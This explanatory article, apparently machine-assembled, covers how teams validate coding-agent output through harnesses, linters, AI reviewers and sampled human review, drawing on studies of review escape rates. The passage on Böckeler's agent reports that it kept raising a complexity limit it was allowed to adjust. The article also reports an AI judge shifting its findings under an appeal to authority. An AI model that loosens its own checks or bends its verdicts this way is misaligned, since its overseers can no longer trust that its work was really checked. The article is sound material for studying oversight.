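# How to validate AI-generated output without inspecting every item

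## What does it mean to validate a process instead of each output?

Structural validation builds confidence in an AI system's output by examining the process that produces it: the system's instructions, tools and permissions, and the automatic checks its work must pass. The alternative is inspection, where a person reads every item. Structural validation is most developed in software, where AI systems called coding agents write and change programs by themselves, using a file editor, a command line and a test runner.

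Meta uses an agent called RACER for routine coding jobs such as removing dead code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that RACER was adding about 3,000 changes a week to Meta's software at the time of their study. Meta leaves most of the decision about which changes a person reads to a second system, RADAR. RADAR first checks the type of job that produced the change, which must have had no production incidents over the past 60 days, few reversals and few rejections by human reviewers. A machine-learning model then scores the risk of the individual change, an AI model reads the code, and conventional automatic checks run. A change that passes every step can go in without a human reading it, and the rest go to human reviewers.

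Other teams have different rules about which changes a person must review. At the payments company Stripe, agents write over 1,300 accepted changes a week and, according to the second part of Stripe's *Minions*, people review all of them. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, has moved towards Meta's position. An AI reviewer can now approve changes from the project's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

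### The basic terms

A software team keeps a shared master copy of its program, called the codebase. A programmer or an agent works on a separate copy, then submits the lines to remove and add as a pull request (Meta calls it a "diff"). Automatic checks run on it and reviewers comment. If the team accepts it, someone merges it into the master copy. A merged change may reach users soon afterwards, so the merge is a natural place to stop a mistake.

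An *output* is a single item that an AI system produces, such as a pull request, a report, a database record or a mathematical proof. A *specification* states what an output must do or contain. A *check* is any procedure that returns a verdict on an output, whether a program, an AI model or a person carries it out. An *oracle* is the source of the right answer that a check compares the output with. For a payment date that an agent copied from an invoice, the oracle is the invoice. For a summary of a patient's history, the oracle may have to be a doctor. The *harness* is everything around the AI model that shapes and checks its work, including instructions, tools, permissions, tests and feedback.

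The *escape rate* is the share of defective outputs that pass all checks. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 changes, 50 of them defective, and the checks stop 45 of the 50. Five escape, so the escape rate is 5/50, or 10%. Among the 955 changes that get through, about 0.5% are defective. More generally, if a share *d* of outputs is defective, the escape rate is *e*, and the checks never reject a good output, then the share of defects among accepted outputs is

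*d·e* / (1 − *d*(1 − *e*)).

When *d* is small, this is close to *d* times *e*, so a team can halve the defects that reach users either by halving the number the agent makes or by halving the share that gets through.

A single check can have a high escape rate and still be useful. To illustrate how Meta tunes its risk model, Adams and colleagues describe a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that later cause a production incident. Alone, that check would have a 40% escape rate for incident-causing changes, so it needs other checks after it.

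Outside such exercises, the escape rate is hard to observe because a team learns of an escaped defect only when somebody notices it, so teams watch proxies instead. Wang and two colleagues (2026) write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that their team at the AI company Anthropic aims to minimize human review time without increasing reverts (merged changes that someone later undoes) or incidents. Both counts miss defects that haven't caused problems yet.

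### Where human effort can go

If people stop reading every output, their effort can go to four other points in an output's life.

The earliest point is before generation, when people write instructions and decide the software's architecture, meaning how it divides into parts and which parts may depend on which. Stripe gives its agents rule files, most of which apply only when the agent works in a particular directory, because the codebase is too large for many universal rules. Abnormal AI, a security company, settles the design in a written plan before any code exists. In the company's *Make Every PR Prove Itself*, the plan also lists the evidence required of the finished change. The financial technology company Imprint began feeding internal documents to its agents, found that much of the material was wrong, and set about correcting or removing the bad documents, according to *Shipping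 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026).

During generation, people control what the agent may do and how quickly it learns of its mistakes. Stripe's agents run on machines with no access to the internet or to live systems, so nobody has to approve each action. Each time an agent submits code, a small program picks the relevant style and error checks and runs them in under five seconds. Stripe then runs a selection of its more than three million tests and sends failures without an automatic fix back to the agent. It allows at most two rounds because further rounds cost money and help less and less. At Imprint, an agent can read every configuration setting and propose a new value, but only a person can approve it.

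Once the output exists, you can check it with tests, proofs (mathematical demonstrations that a program meets its specification in every case), AI reviewers, and people reading a sample. Imprint also looks at pull requests in batches to find themes that no single pull request would reveal.

After release, a team can monitor changes and reverse those that cause problems. Meta introduces changes in stages, and engineers monitor logs so that they can roll back quickly. This safeguard works for errors that can be undone, such as a misplaced button, but works poorly for a leaked customer record, which a rollback cannot retrieve.

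How a team responds to errors that get past its checks also matters. Imprint has a fast track for pull requests that meet written criteria, including fewer than 1,000 lines, no serious findings from the AI reviewer, and an author with at least ten earlier merges in that part of the software. Under the rule described in *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026), the team must treat any error that comes through the fast track as a failure of the system and repair it, for instance by improving the AI reviewer or the tests.

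### Guides and sensors, computational and inferential

In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, first sorts these measures by timing. Guides steer an agent before it acts. Sensors check the result and feed back what is wrong so that the agent can correct itself. In the formula above, guides lower *d*, while sensors lower *e* and return the defective output for repair. Böckeler argues for using both, because an agent with only sensors keeps repeating the same mistakes, and with only guides nobody finds out whether the rules worked.

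Her second distinction is about how a control runs. Computational controls are deterministic: a program executes them, usually in milliseconds to seconds, and the same input should give the same result. Inferential controls rely on an AI model's judgement. They are slower, cost more and can vary between runs, but they can address questions of meaning that no fixed rule covers. The two distinctions cross:

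| | Computational | Inferential |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | An OpenRewrite recipe: a ready-made transformation that the agent can call to make the same edit correctly in hundreds of places | An AGENTS.md file: conventions in ordinary prose, which the agent reads before it starts |
| Sensor | An ArchUnit test: it fails when one part of a program uses another part that the architecture puts off limits | An AI code review: a model reads the finished change and comments on it |

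Guides and sensors can be ordinary tools. SE Radio's *Birgitta Boeckeler on harness engineering for AI agents* (2026) lists plain text files as guides and SonarQube and Semgrep as sensors. Both are widely used programs that scan code for suspicious patterns.

A deterministic test with a mistaken expectation gives the same wrong result every time. In practice, some tests are not fully deterministic either. Stripe has automated tickets for "flaky" tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change in the code. The distinction between the two columns is also less clear when an AI model writes the tests, because such a test runs computationally but its oracle came from a model's judgement. Böckeler observes that many teams who give their agents high autonomy rely on tests of this kind, and in April 2026 she judged the tests not yet good enough for that. She also lists failures that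 neither type of sensor catches reliably, including misunderstood instructions.

A team whose sensors never fire should ask whether the work is good or the sensors are bad. She leaves that question open, but laboratories have a standard way to answer it about their own equipment.

### The laboratory-instrument argument

In *Research with AI Agents* (2026), Johannes Lotz and Markus Wenzel, who work on digital medicine at the Fraunhofer research organisation, point out that a laboratory validates an analyser against reference standards and does not re-check it at every use. Technicians run samples with known values and compare the readings. If the agreement is good enough, they trust later readings of samples with unknown values. The laboratory verifies the tool instead of each result. Lotz and Wenzel argue that if this is acceptable for blood tests, it should be acceptable for AI.

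Lotz and Wenzel attach a condition: the task must be fixed, and the validation data must represent it. A simple model of measurement helps to show why. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) writes an instrument's signal as

*z* = *g*(*q*, *s*, *e*) + *ε*,

where *q* is the true quantity, *s* the state of the instrument, *e* the environment (here not the escape rate) and *ε* the error. Calibration establishes how *z* relates to *q* over the range of samples, states and surroundings that the technicians tried. Outside that range they are extrapolating. Even inside it, instruments drift, so "validated once" is shorthand. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026), which applies the analogy to medical AI, calls for periodic recalibration and for monitoring in use. A new version of the underlying AI model is presumably a reason to recalibrate as well, since the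 instrument itself has changed.

An agent breaks the condition in a more basic way because it gets a different task with each call, such as a literature search, then a statistical analysis, then a piece of code. Validation on a set of trial tasks measures only average performance over those tasks, so an agent that succeeds on 95% of them may still fail half the time on the kind of task it receives today. Lotz and Wenzel consider how to validate such systems an open question.

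The context of a request can affect an AI judge's findings in ways that don't arise with a laboratory instrument. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) tests an AI judge as one would test an instrument, using organic-chemistry material with known errors and a verified control. The judge missed two deviations at first, then found them when a follow-up request invoked authority, though the scientific evidence had not changed. It also raised speculative concerns about the control, which was correct. This was a single run that combined several kinds of pressure, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

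Meta's rules apply the condition without using the analogy. Some of its bulk edits come from fully specified transformations that involve no AI model. Meta vets each transformation once, and the resulting changes skip individual AI review. Adams and colleagues explain that edits generated by a language model may each vary with the surrounding code and the model's output, so each goes through risk scoring and AI review separately. RACER's jobs fall in between. Each type has a fixed prompt and a track record, and an approved type with a strong record gets a looser risk threshold, so that the safest 50% of changes qualify instead of the safest 20%. Each change still goes through the checks. Meta treats a good record over many similar tasks as evidence about the next one, but as weaker evidence than a fixed procedure would give.

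Lotz and Wenzel suggest preserving part of the argument by validating the modules an agent uses. An image-analysis model or a database query has a fixed task, so a laboratory can validate it like an analyser. This doesn't validate how the agent combines the modules, meaning which one it decides to call and with which inputs. They rely on human review to check those decisions, and the review is faster when the system records its intermediate steps. Their example is a cancer decision-support system that links each step to a named source, so that a doctor can check the steps one at a time.

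The same reasoning applies to the harness. An agent's task changes from call to call, but a check can have the same job every day, so a team can validate it by feeding it known defects and counting how many it stops. This practice, called fault seeding, directly estimates the escape rate, but the planted defects must again resemble those the agent really makes. A team can also try out a check on live work. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which sells an automatic approval tool for pull requests, advises most customers to run the tool first in a mode where it only observes. Customers can then compare its verdicts with those of people on their own code before any verdict takes effect.

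### Three claims that a pass can seem to support

Even a validated check supports only the claim it tests, and people often confuse three claims about an output: that it follows the rules, that it is correct, and that it is what the user wanted. Suppose an agent extracts payment deadlines from supplier invoices. An output follows the rules if it is a valid date later than the invoice date. It is correct if it matches the deadline printed on the invoice. But the accounts department may have wanted the earlier date by which it could pay at a discount. A program can check the first claim by itself, checking the second requires the invoice, and checking the third requires someone from accounts.

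An output can follow every rule and still be incorrect. Abnormal AI requires its agents to supply proof with each change, and one supplied a screenshot of a web page that had loaded with a success code and the right title but was blank. The company's screenshot tool now reports what fraction of the pixels differ from the most common colour, so a rule can catch blank pages, but this doesn't help with other kinds of error. Outside software, Lotz and Wenzel describe AI-written citations in which the source exists and fits the topic but does not support the statement. Checking only that each source exists would miss these, which they estimate make up roughly a quarter to a half of citations from current models with web search.

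Output can be correct but unwanted when the specification doesn't capture what people want. *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (Danjou, 2026) gives the example of a flawless reorganisation of code for a feature that the company is about to drop. Danjou's company sells tools for merging code, but the example holds regardless. Böckeler makes the related point that no sensor can check correctness if the human never clearly specified what they wanted. Her "correctness" covers both the second claim here, that the output is correct, and the third, that it is wanted. It helps to separate them because more testing can improve the evidence for the second without improving the evidence for the third.

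At Abnormal AI, people settle the third claim, that a change is well designed, at the planning stage. When the pull request opens, the remaining question is whether the change works, which can be settled with evidence. This approach depends on people knowing what they want before they see it. If they realize only on seeing the finished product that they asked for the wrong thing, it will already have passed every check against the plan.

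## Why does reading every output stop working?

A team can read every output only while it has enough hours to keep up with its AI systems. In software, developers usually review each other's changes, so the time available for review grows with the number of developers. If each developer uses AI to produce twice as many changes, each reviewer has twice as much to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company where this happened. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Some figures in the November 2026 revision differ from those in the July version.

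### Output and review at one company

Developers took up the AI tools in different months, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output with the change over the same period among coworkers who hadn't started yet. A plain before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed in those months, including pressure from the target itself. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting with AI, while coworkers who haven't started go from 20 to 22. The developer would presumably have reached 22 without AI, so the estimated effect of AI is the increase from 22 to 26, or about 18%.

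Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. It assumes that without AI the two groups would have changed in parallel. Developers' output was flat in the months before they adopted AI, which supports the assumption. But the design can't rule out that some developers changed other habits in the month they adopted AI.

In the study's preferred model, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026, as use accumulated. The size of the effect is uncertain, because two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect than the study's baseline method, and one of those estimates was not statistically significant. The raw count grew more, from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Reviewers had to handle all of these pull requests, whatever caused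 the increase.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of people reviewing them by a factor of 1.5, so the number of pull requests per human reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. AI reviewers took on most of the additional review. The table converts the reported shares into counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

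| Pull requests with | Before, out of 100 | After, as a share | After, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68% | 211 |
| A written human comment | about 39 | about 21% | about 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 32% | 99 |
| An AI review | about 19 | about 84% | about 260 |

The share of changes that no person reviewed about tripled, but their number rose about ninefold. The ninefold figure is rough because He and colleagues measure volume against January to April 2025 but don't say which month the starting review shares come from. If people were reviewing 85% of pull requests in early 2025, the increase was nearly sevenfold, and at 93% it was about fourteenfold. Some of the unreviewed changes never reached the shared codebase. Developers may also have read their agents' changes before submitting them, which review records wouldn't show.

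People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. A reviewer can read carefully, find nothing wrong and approve without commenting, so these numbers don't show how closely people read. Still, the amount of work doubled and the typical reviewer commented no more often, which suggests there was little spare capacity for detailed review.

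These review figures are company-wide trends that the difference-in-differences design doesn't cover, and they come from one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects. But public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. When people took part, they were often giving the agent instructions instead of independently evaluating its work. A count of human reviews can therefore overstate how much checking people do.

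Whether people review code may depend more on how much each contributor submits than on whether an AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI in open-source AI research and development projects. The review rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. The rate was below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", who apparently run many agents at once.

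AI-written code may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

### Did quality fall?

He and colleagues found no clear sign that it did. The company's merge rate for pull requests drifted down from 91% to 85%, and after adjusting for size, AI-written changes were as likely to be merged as other changes by the same author in the same month. They point out that a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient. Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. They fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and a developer's share of reverts did not rise after they adopted AI.

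The study also looked at whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within seven days of such a change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's software than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which defects would not explain. These developers were more active in general, and the study found no significant increase in the share of their activity that went to repairs.

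All these measures could stay flat while defects build up. Somebody has to notice a defect before reverting or fixing it, and people were now reviewing a smaller share of the changes. Reverts also come after the changes they undo, so when volume is growing quickly, this month's reverts undo changes from an earlier, smaller month and make up a smaller share of this month's total. The changes that the company labels as AI-written may also be safer ones to begin with. Finally, the comparison of follow-up fixes is between AI-written and other changes. Comparing changes that people reviewed with similar ones they didn't would test human review more directly.

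However, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's records of reported bugs, He and colleagues cannot tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out some harm to quality. This is a reasonable conclusion from measures that cover a short period. If the company had begun shipping many badly broken changes, reverts would probably have jumped within weeks. Code that works today but is hard to change next year would not show up in the same way, and neither would an undiscovered security hole.

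Quality may also have held up because the reviews the company dropped had caught few defects. Inspection research from before AI coding tools makes this plausible.

### How many defects a reader finds

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper that argues for replacing human inspection with coding agents, traces formal code inspection to a 1976 paper by Michael Fagan at IBM. Fagan's method had several stages, including preparation, a meeting and follow-up, and could take up to 3% of a project's total effort. Modern review is lighter. The position paper cites Bacchelli and Bird, who found that reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and the purpose of a change, although finding defects is a main reason for reviews. It also cites Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews at Microsoft mainly spread knowledge and make code easier to maintain, and do not find deep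 logic errors.

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% were not functional defects, meaning they didn't make the program do the wrong thing. This figure covers only the defects reviewers found, so it doesn't show how many functional defects they missed.

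To measure the escape rate, the share of defects a reader misses, you need to know how many defects there were to begin with. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) used data from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers log their own defects and working time. It analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. Developers who reviewed their own work at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two-thirds of those in their designs. Even a careful reader can therefore have an escape rate approaching 50% for code. Reading speed still mattered after the analysis accounted for differences in the developers' ability.

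At that speed, reading everything takes up a large part of the working month. The average developer at the company that He and colleagues studied changed about 5,200 lines a month in early 2025 and about 12,500 in April 2026. Reading those lines once at 200 an hour would have taken 26 hours a month per developer at first and 63 hours later, about 40% of a 160-hour month. The true requirement is probably lower, because some lines, such as those in files that a program generates, need little attention. A vendor's study of code review, described in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, allows up to 500 lines an hour, which would reduce the later figure to 25 hours. It also recommends giving a reviewer about 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400.

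More careful inspections took more effort at NASA. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) covers 2,529 inspections of code, designs and other documents. Inspections that kept to NASA's recommended number of pages per hour found 13.8 defects on average, against 6.5 for the rest, but they took more effort in total and found fewer defects per hour of effort. The evidence that slowing down helps is mixed. Teams may have slowed down for documents they expected to be full of defects, and in inspections from 1995 onwards, pace made no significant difference, though only 23 of those with usable data kept to the recommended range.

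The returns diminish partly because each reader leaves fewer defects for the next one to find. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are defective, and a reader spends 20 minutes on each change and catches half of the defects. The reader works 333 hours and finds 25, at about 13 hours per defect. A second reader who spends the same time and also catches half of the remaining defects finds 12 or 13, at about 27 hours each. A third needs about 53 hours per defect. This assumes that the readers' mistakes are independent. If they tend to overlook the same difficult defects, each additional reader finds even fewer.

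Automatic checks further reduce the number of defects found per hour of reading, and better checks reduce it more. Suppose the checks stop 45 of the 50 defective changes before anyone reads them. The remaining 955 changes contain five defects. Reading them all takes 318 hours and finds two or three, at about 127 hours per defect.

### When defects are rare

That calculation assumes that people still catch half of the defects when only one change in 190 has one. They would probably catch fewer, judging by experiments on visual search, where people look for a target in a picture. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced how often the target was present from 50% to 1% in 2005, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

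Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. The targets they look for are rarer than those in most experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in both cancer screening and baggage checks.

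One explanation is that people change how much evidence they want before reporting a target, which Caruso and colleagues call a shift in criterion. Someone who has checked hundreds of harmless bags expects the next one to be harmless too, and dismisses a doubtful shape that they would have reported if weapons were common. Another explanation is loss of attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time. Their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes most of the misses to mind wandering.

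The effect is hard to counter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in later work, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also led to more false alarms. Rewards can improve the detection of rare targets, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a target's frequency had a stronger effect than the reward for finding it.

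These results are evidence against adding a second reviewer or telling people to slow down, the obvious ways to make review more careful. The remedy that worked was to plant defects so that reviewers stayed used to finding something, which resembles fault seeding applied to people.

The effect could be larger or smaller in code review than in visual search because the tasks differ. A reviewer spends minutes or hours on a change and usually doesn't know what the defect will look like, whereas a person in a search experiment looks for a known kind of target. The experiments are probably a better guide to repetitive work, such as comparing thousands of extracted payment dates with the original invoices.

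### Reading with an AI review at hand

A team might hope to read faster by letting an AI reviewer go first. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 developers, who completed 72 reviews of small programs. The programs contained 48 planted issues, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. In a third of the reviews, the developers worked alone. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments.

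Developers who received an AI review and developers who worked alone both found a median of 50% of the planted issues. The AI reviews already contained 42% on average, so the developers who received one added very little. If they had searched as thoroughly as those who worked alone, and their finds had been independent of the AI's, they would have reached about 71% (the AI's 42% plus half of the remaining 58%). Some of the gap may exist because people and the AI notice the same easy problems, but the developers' behaviour also changed. They kept 89% of the issues the AI had raised, and their comments clustered on the lines it had pointed to. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those with an AI review.

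The reviews that started from AI comments listed more issues, 11.8 on average against 7.7, but the additional ones were mostly minor. One of the errors GPT-4 missed was serious. A program that was supposed to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) used base 8 instead.

For the remaining third of the reviews, the researchers wrote a review that covered every planted issue and told the developers that an AI had produced it. The developers kept nearly all of it, so they did well on the planted issues, but they took as long as those who worked alone because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. This suggests that even an excellent AI reviewer saves a team little time if a person still has to verify what it reports.

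The experiment was small and the AI model is now old. Newer AI reviewers may find a larger share of defects, but a better list of comments doesn't by itself make people look for defects that aren't on it. This over-reliance could affect much of the review people still do. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed 68% of pull requests by the end and AI reviewed 84%, so at least 52% had both. If the AI's comments appeared first, those human reviewers were in the same position as the developers in the experiment. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI review only after they have submitted their own.

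### Where reading everything still makes sense

Reading an output is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent is larger than the cost of reading. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are defective when they reach the reader, *r* the share of those defects that the reader catches, *c* the cost of reading one output and *H* the harm that an average escaped defect does. Reading every output pays when

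*p·r·H* > *c*, or equivalently *H* > *c* / (*p·r*).

In the example with automatic checks, *p* is 5/955, *r* is one half and *c* is 20 minutes, so reading is worthwhile if an average defect does more harm than 127 hours of work would cost. A misplaced button does far less harm than that. A leak of customer records or a wrong dose in a treatment plan can do far more, and a rollback can't undo it. The threshold rises if people catch a smaller share of rare defects, but a serious enough error still exceeds it.

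These studies offer little direct evidence on high-stakes work. The closest is a group of 15 NASA inspections of flight software. The inspections in this group that followed the guidelines found more defects and took less effort, a combination Shull and Seaman saw in no other group they tested. With so few inspections, the result was not statistically significant.

Low volume is a simpler reason to read everything. A team that merges ten changes a week, each 61 lines long, can read them all in about three hours at 200 lines an hour. It would also struggle to show that automatic checks could replace reading. If 5% of its changes were defective, it would have only 26 defects a year to test the checks on.

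At this scale, reading may even save as much work as it takes. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) analyses data from Personal Software Process courses and concludes that developers who review their own work before testing it can improve quality at no net increase in cost. This applies less clearly to code from an agent, since the reader didn't write it and must first work out what it does. But that effort also keeps people familiar with their own software, a benefit that defect counts don't measure.

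A company can still have people read every output when volume is high. Stripe, for example, has people review every change that its agents write. A company that does this should also track how long reviewers spend on each change and how often they comment, because even if every change is reviewed, most of the reviews could be approvals without comment.

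## How can the working environment make wrong outputs less likely?

Besides reviewing an agent's output, a team can change the conditions in which the agent works so that it makes fewer defects and repairs many of the rest before anyone looks at the result. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI used this approach to build a software product without writing any code by hand.

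### OpenAI's project

The team started with an empty codebase in late August 2025. Five months later it held about a million lines, including documentation and internal tools, from roughly 1,500 pull requests. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote all of it, including the tests and the programs that check the code. Three engineers directed Codex at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI and some outside testers used the product.

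An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change, reviews it, asks other agents for reviews and revises it until they approve it. Human review of pull requests is optional, and Codex often merges its own. Reading everything would have taken up most of the team's time. At 200 lines an hour, the careful pace in Kemerer and Paulk's data, a million lines take 5,000 hours to review, or about 31 working months. Over the five-month period, three engineers have 15 working months and seven have 35.

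Early progress was slow because, according to Lopopolo, the environment lacked the tools and structure that Codex needed. When Codex failed at a task, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex add it.

Much of what they added concerns architecture. Each business area of the program, such as its settings, has the same layers in the same order: types, configuration, data access, services, runtime and user interface. Code in one layer may use code from another only if that layer comes earlier in the order. Functions that every area needs, such as login, come in through a single interface. One-way dependencies limit how far the effects of a change can spread. Changing a button can't break a service, for example, because no service uses the user interface.

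Linters, which are programs that check code against fixed rules without running it, enforce the layers. The team's custom linters also enforce naming conventions and file size limits, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the fault. Rules like these are invariants, meaning that every output must satisfy them. Codex can write the code in any way that satisfies them.

Another invariant is that the program must check the structure of outside data on entry. If a required payment date is empty, for example, the program can reject the record at once. Without the check, the empty value may pass through several layers and cause a failure far from its source, or a wrong result that nobody notices. The team requires this validation but lets Codex choose how to do it.

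The team also replaced its single large instruction file with one of about 100 lines that points to a directory of design documents, plans and specifications. The large file had taken up space in the agent's context (the text a model can take into account at one time), buried the important rules among the others and quickly gone out of date. Linters check that the documents are current and link to each other, and an agent looks for passages that no longer match the code.

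These controls weren't enough to keep the code clean, because Codex copies patterns already in the codebase, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday correcting the results by hand. They then wrote their preferences as mechanical rules, such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones. Agents now regularly scan for code that breaks the rules and submit small fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

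### One broken rule, from error to repair

Böckeler's *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) includes a real rule of this type, from a dashboard that shows activity in a company's chat groups. On the server, code in the "clients" folder fetches data from outside systems such as Google Chat, and code in the "services" folder combines that data. The rule is that services may use clients, but not the reverse.

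Suppose someone asks the agent to leave former employees out of the chat statistics. A service already has a function that lists current employees, so the agent imports it into the client that fetches chat messages. The repair then goes as follows:

1. The agent runs dependency-cruiser, a tool that compares every import in the program with the team's rules.
2. The tool finds a file in the clients folder that imports from the services folder, and reports an error.
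3. The error message enters the agent's context. It names the broken rule and restates the whole layering, including that services fetch data through clients.
4. The agent moves the filter into a service, which may use both the chat data and the employee list, and removes the forbidden import.
5. The agent runs the tool again, and the change passes. The same check runs once more on a clean machine after the change joins the shared codebase.

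The request is invented, but the rule and the message are Böckeler's. After she introduced her dependency rules, her agent broke them a few times and used the messages to correct itself.

The wording of the message seems to matter. Böckeler let her agent raise certain limits, such as the maximum length of a function, when it judged that rewriting the code wasn't worthwhile. The only limit it often raised was the one on cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of separate paths through a piece of code. She later found that this was also the only limit whose message lacked her repair guidance. This is a single uncontrolled observation, but it also shows a risk in letting an agent adjust its own limits. Böckeler starts her reviews with the exceptions the agent has granted itself.

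A dependency rule can catch only problems that show up in imports, file names or folders. The agent in the example could have copied the employee function into the clients folder instead. The tool would have found no forbidden import, and the team would have had two versions of the function to maintain.

### Turning a review comment into a rule

Suppose an agent writes server code that prints messages to the console, but the team wants them to go through a logging component. The first time, a reviewer corrects it with a comment on the pull request. The second time, an engineer adds a sentence about it to the documentation. If the agent still does it, the engineer asks the agent to write a linter rule so that reviewers no longer need to make the comment. The rule rejects console output in the server folder, and its error message names the logging component.

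Lopopolo's team turns review comments and user-reported bugs into changes to the documentation or tools, and moves a rule from documentation into code when the documentation isn't enough. Before relying on a new coded rule, a team can run it on the pull requests that prompted the comments. It should flag the old mistakes without flagging correct code.

Böckeler found that AI makes such rules much easier to write, because the agent handles the complicated configuration that used to put people off. But each new set of rules she activated flagged a mix of real and irrelevant problems, and she worries that too much feedback could push an agent into needless rewriting. Many review comments can't become linter rules, because a program that can recognise console output still can't recognise that a feature is more complicated than users need.

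### Do written instructions help?

OpenAI's account shows that a small team can produce a working product with these controls, but how much the controls contributed is unclear because there was no comparison team without them and Lopopolo gives no defect rate. The team estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, but this is its own estimate and OpenAI sells Codex. Lopopolo also warns against assuming the results will carry over to other codebases without similar investment, and doesn't know whether the architecture will stay coherent over years. Experiments that vary one part of a harness at a time provide better evidence about cause and effect.

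The instruction file is the simplest part to vary. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular software projects and 138 tasks from lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4%, and AI-generated files lowered it slightly. Neither effect was statistically significant, but the files raised costs by over 20% on average.

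*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three conditions: no instructions, the whole file in every request, and a set of documents that the agent could consult when needed. The last is the closest test of OpenAI's short map, although for two of the three projects the documents contained much more material than the original file. Across 288 runs on 17 tasks, success rates stayed between 53% and 59% for both agents in all conditions. The experiment was too small to settle the question, since by Khatri's calculation it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

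Khatri also examined runs that had narrowly failed, and concluded that the agents had lacked skill in carrying out the task rather than knowledge of the project. In one run, the agent built the required optimisation but introduced a bug. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) instead attributes many agent failures to missing project context, weak checks and badly set permissions. Each explanation may be right for different failures.

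These experiments measured success by testing whether the finished code worked. A change can pass such tests and still violate the project's architecture, so the results are weak evidence of whether instructions help agents respect it. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents followed the instructions they received, and recommend using the files for unusual conventions and leaving out general overviews of the project. In Khatri's study, a warning that one project's full test suite took over 20 minutes seemed to lead one of the agents to run it less often, but there were too few tasks to be sure.

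### Does the form of the architecture matter?

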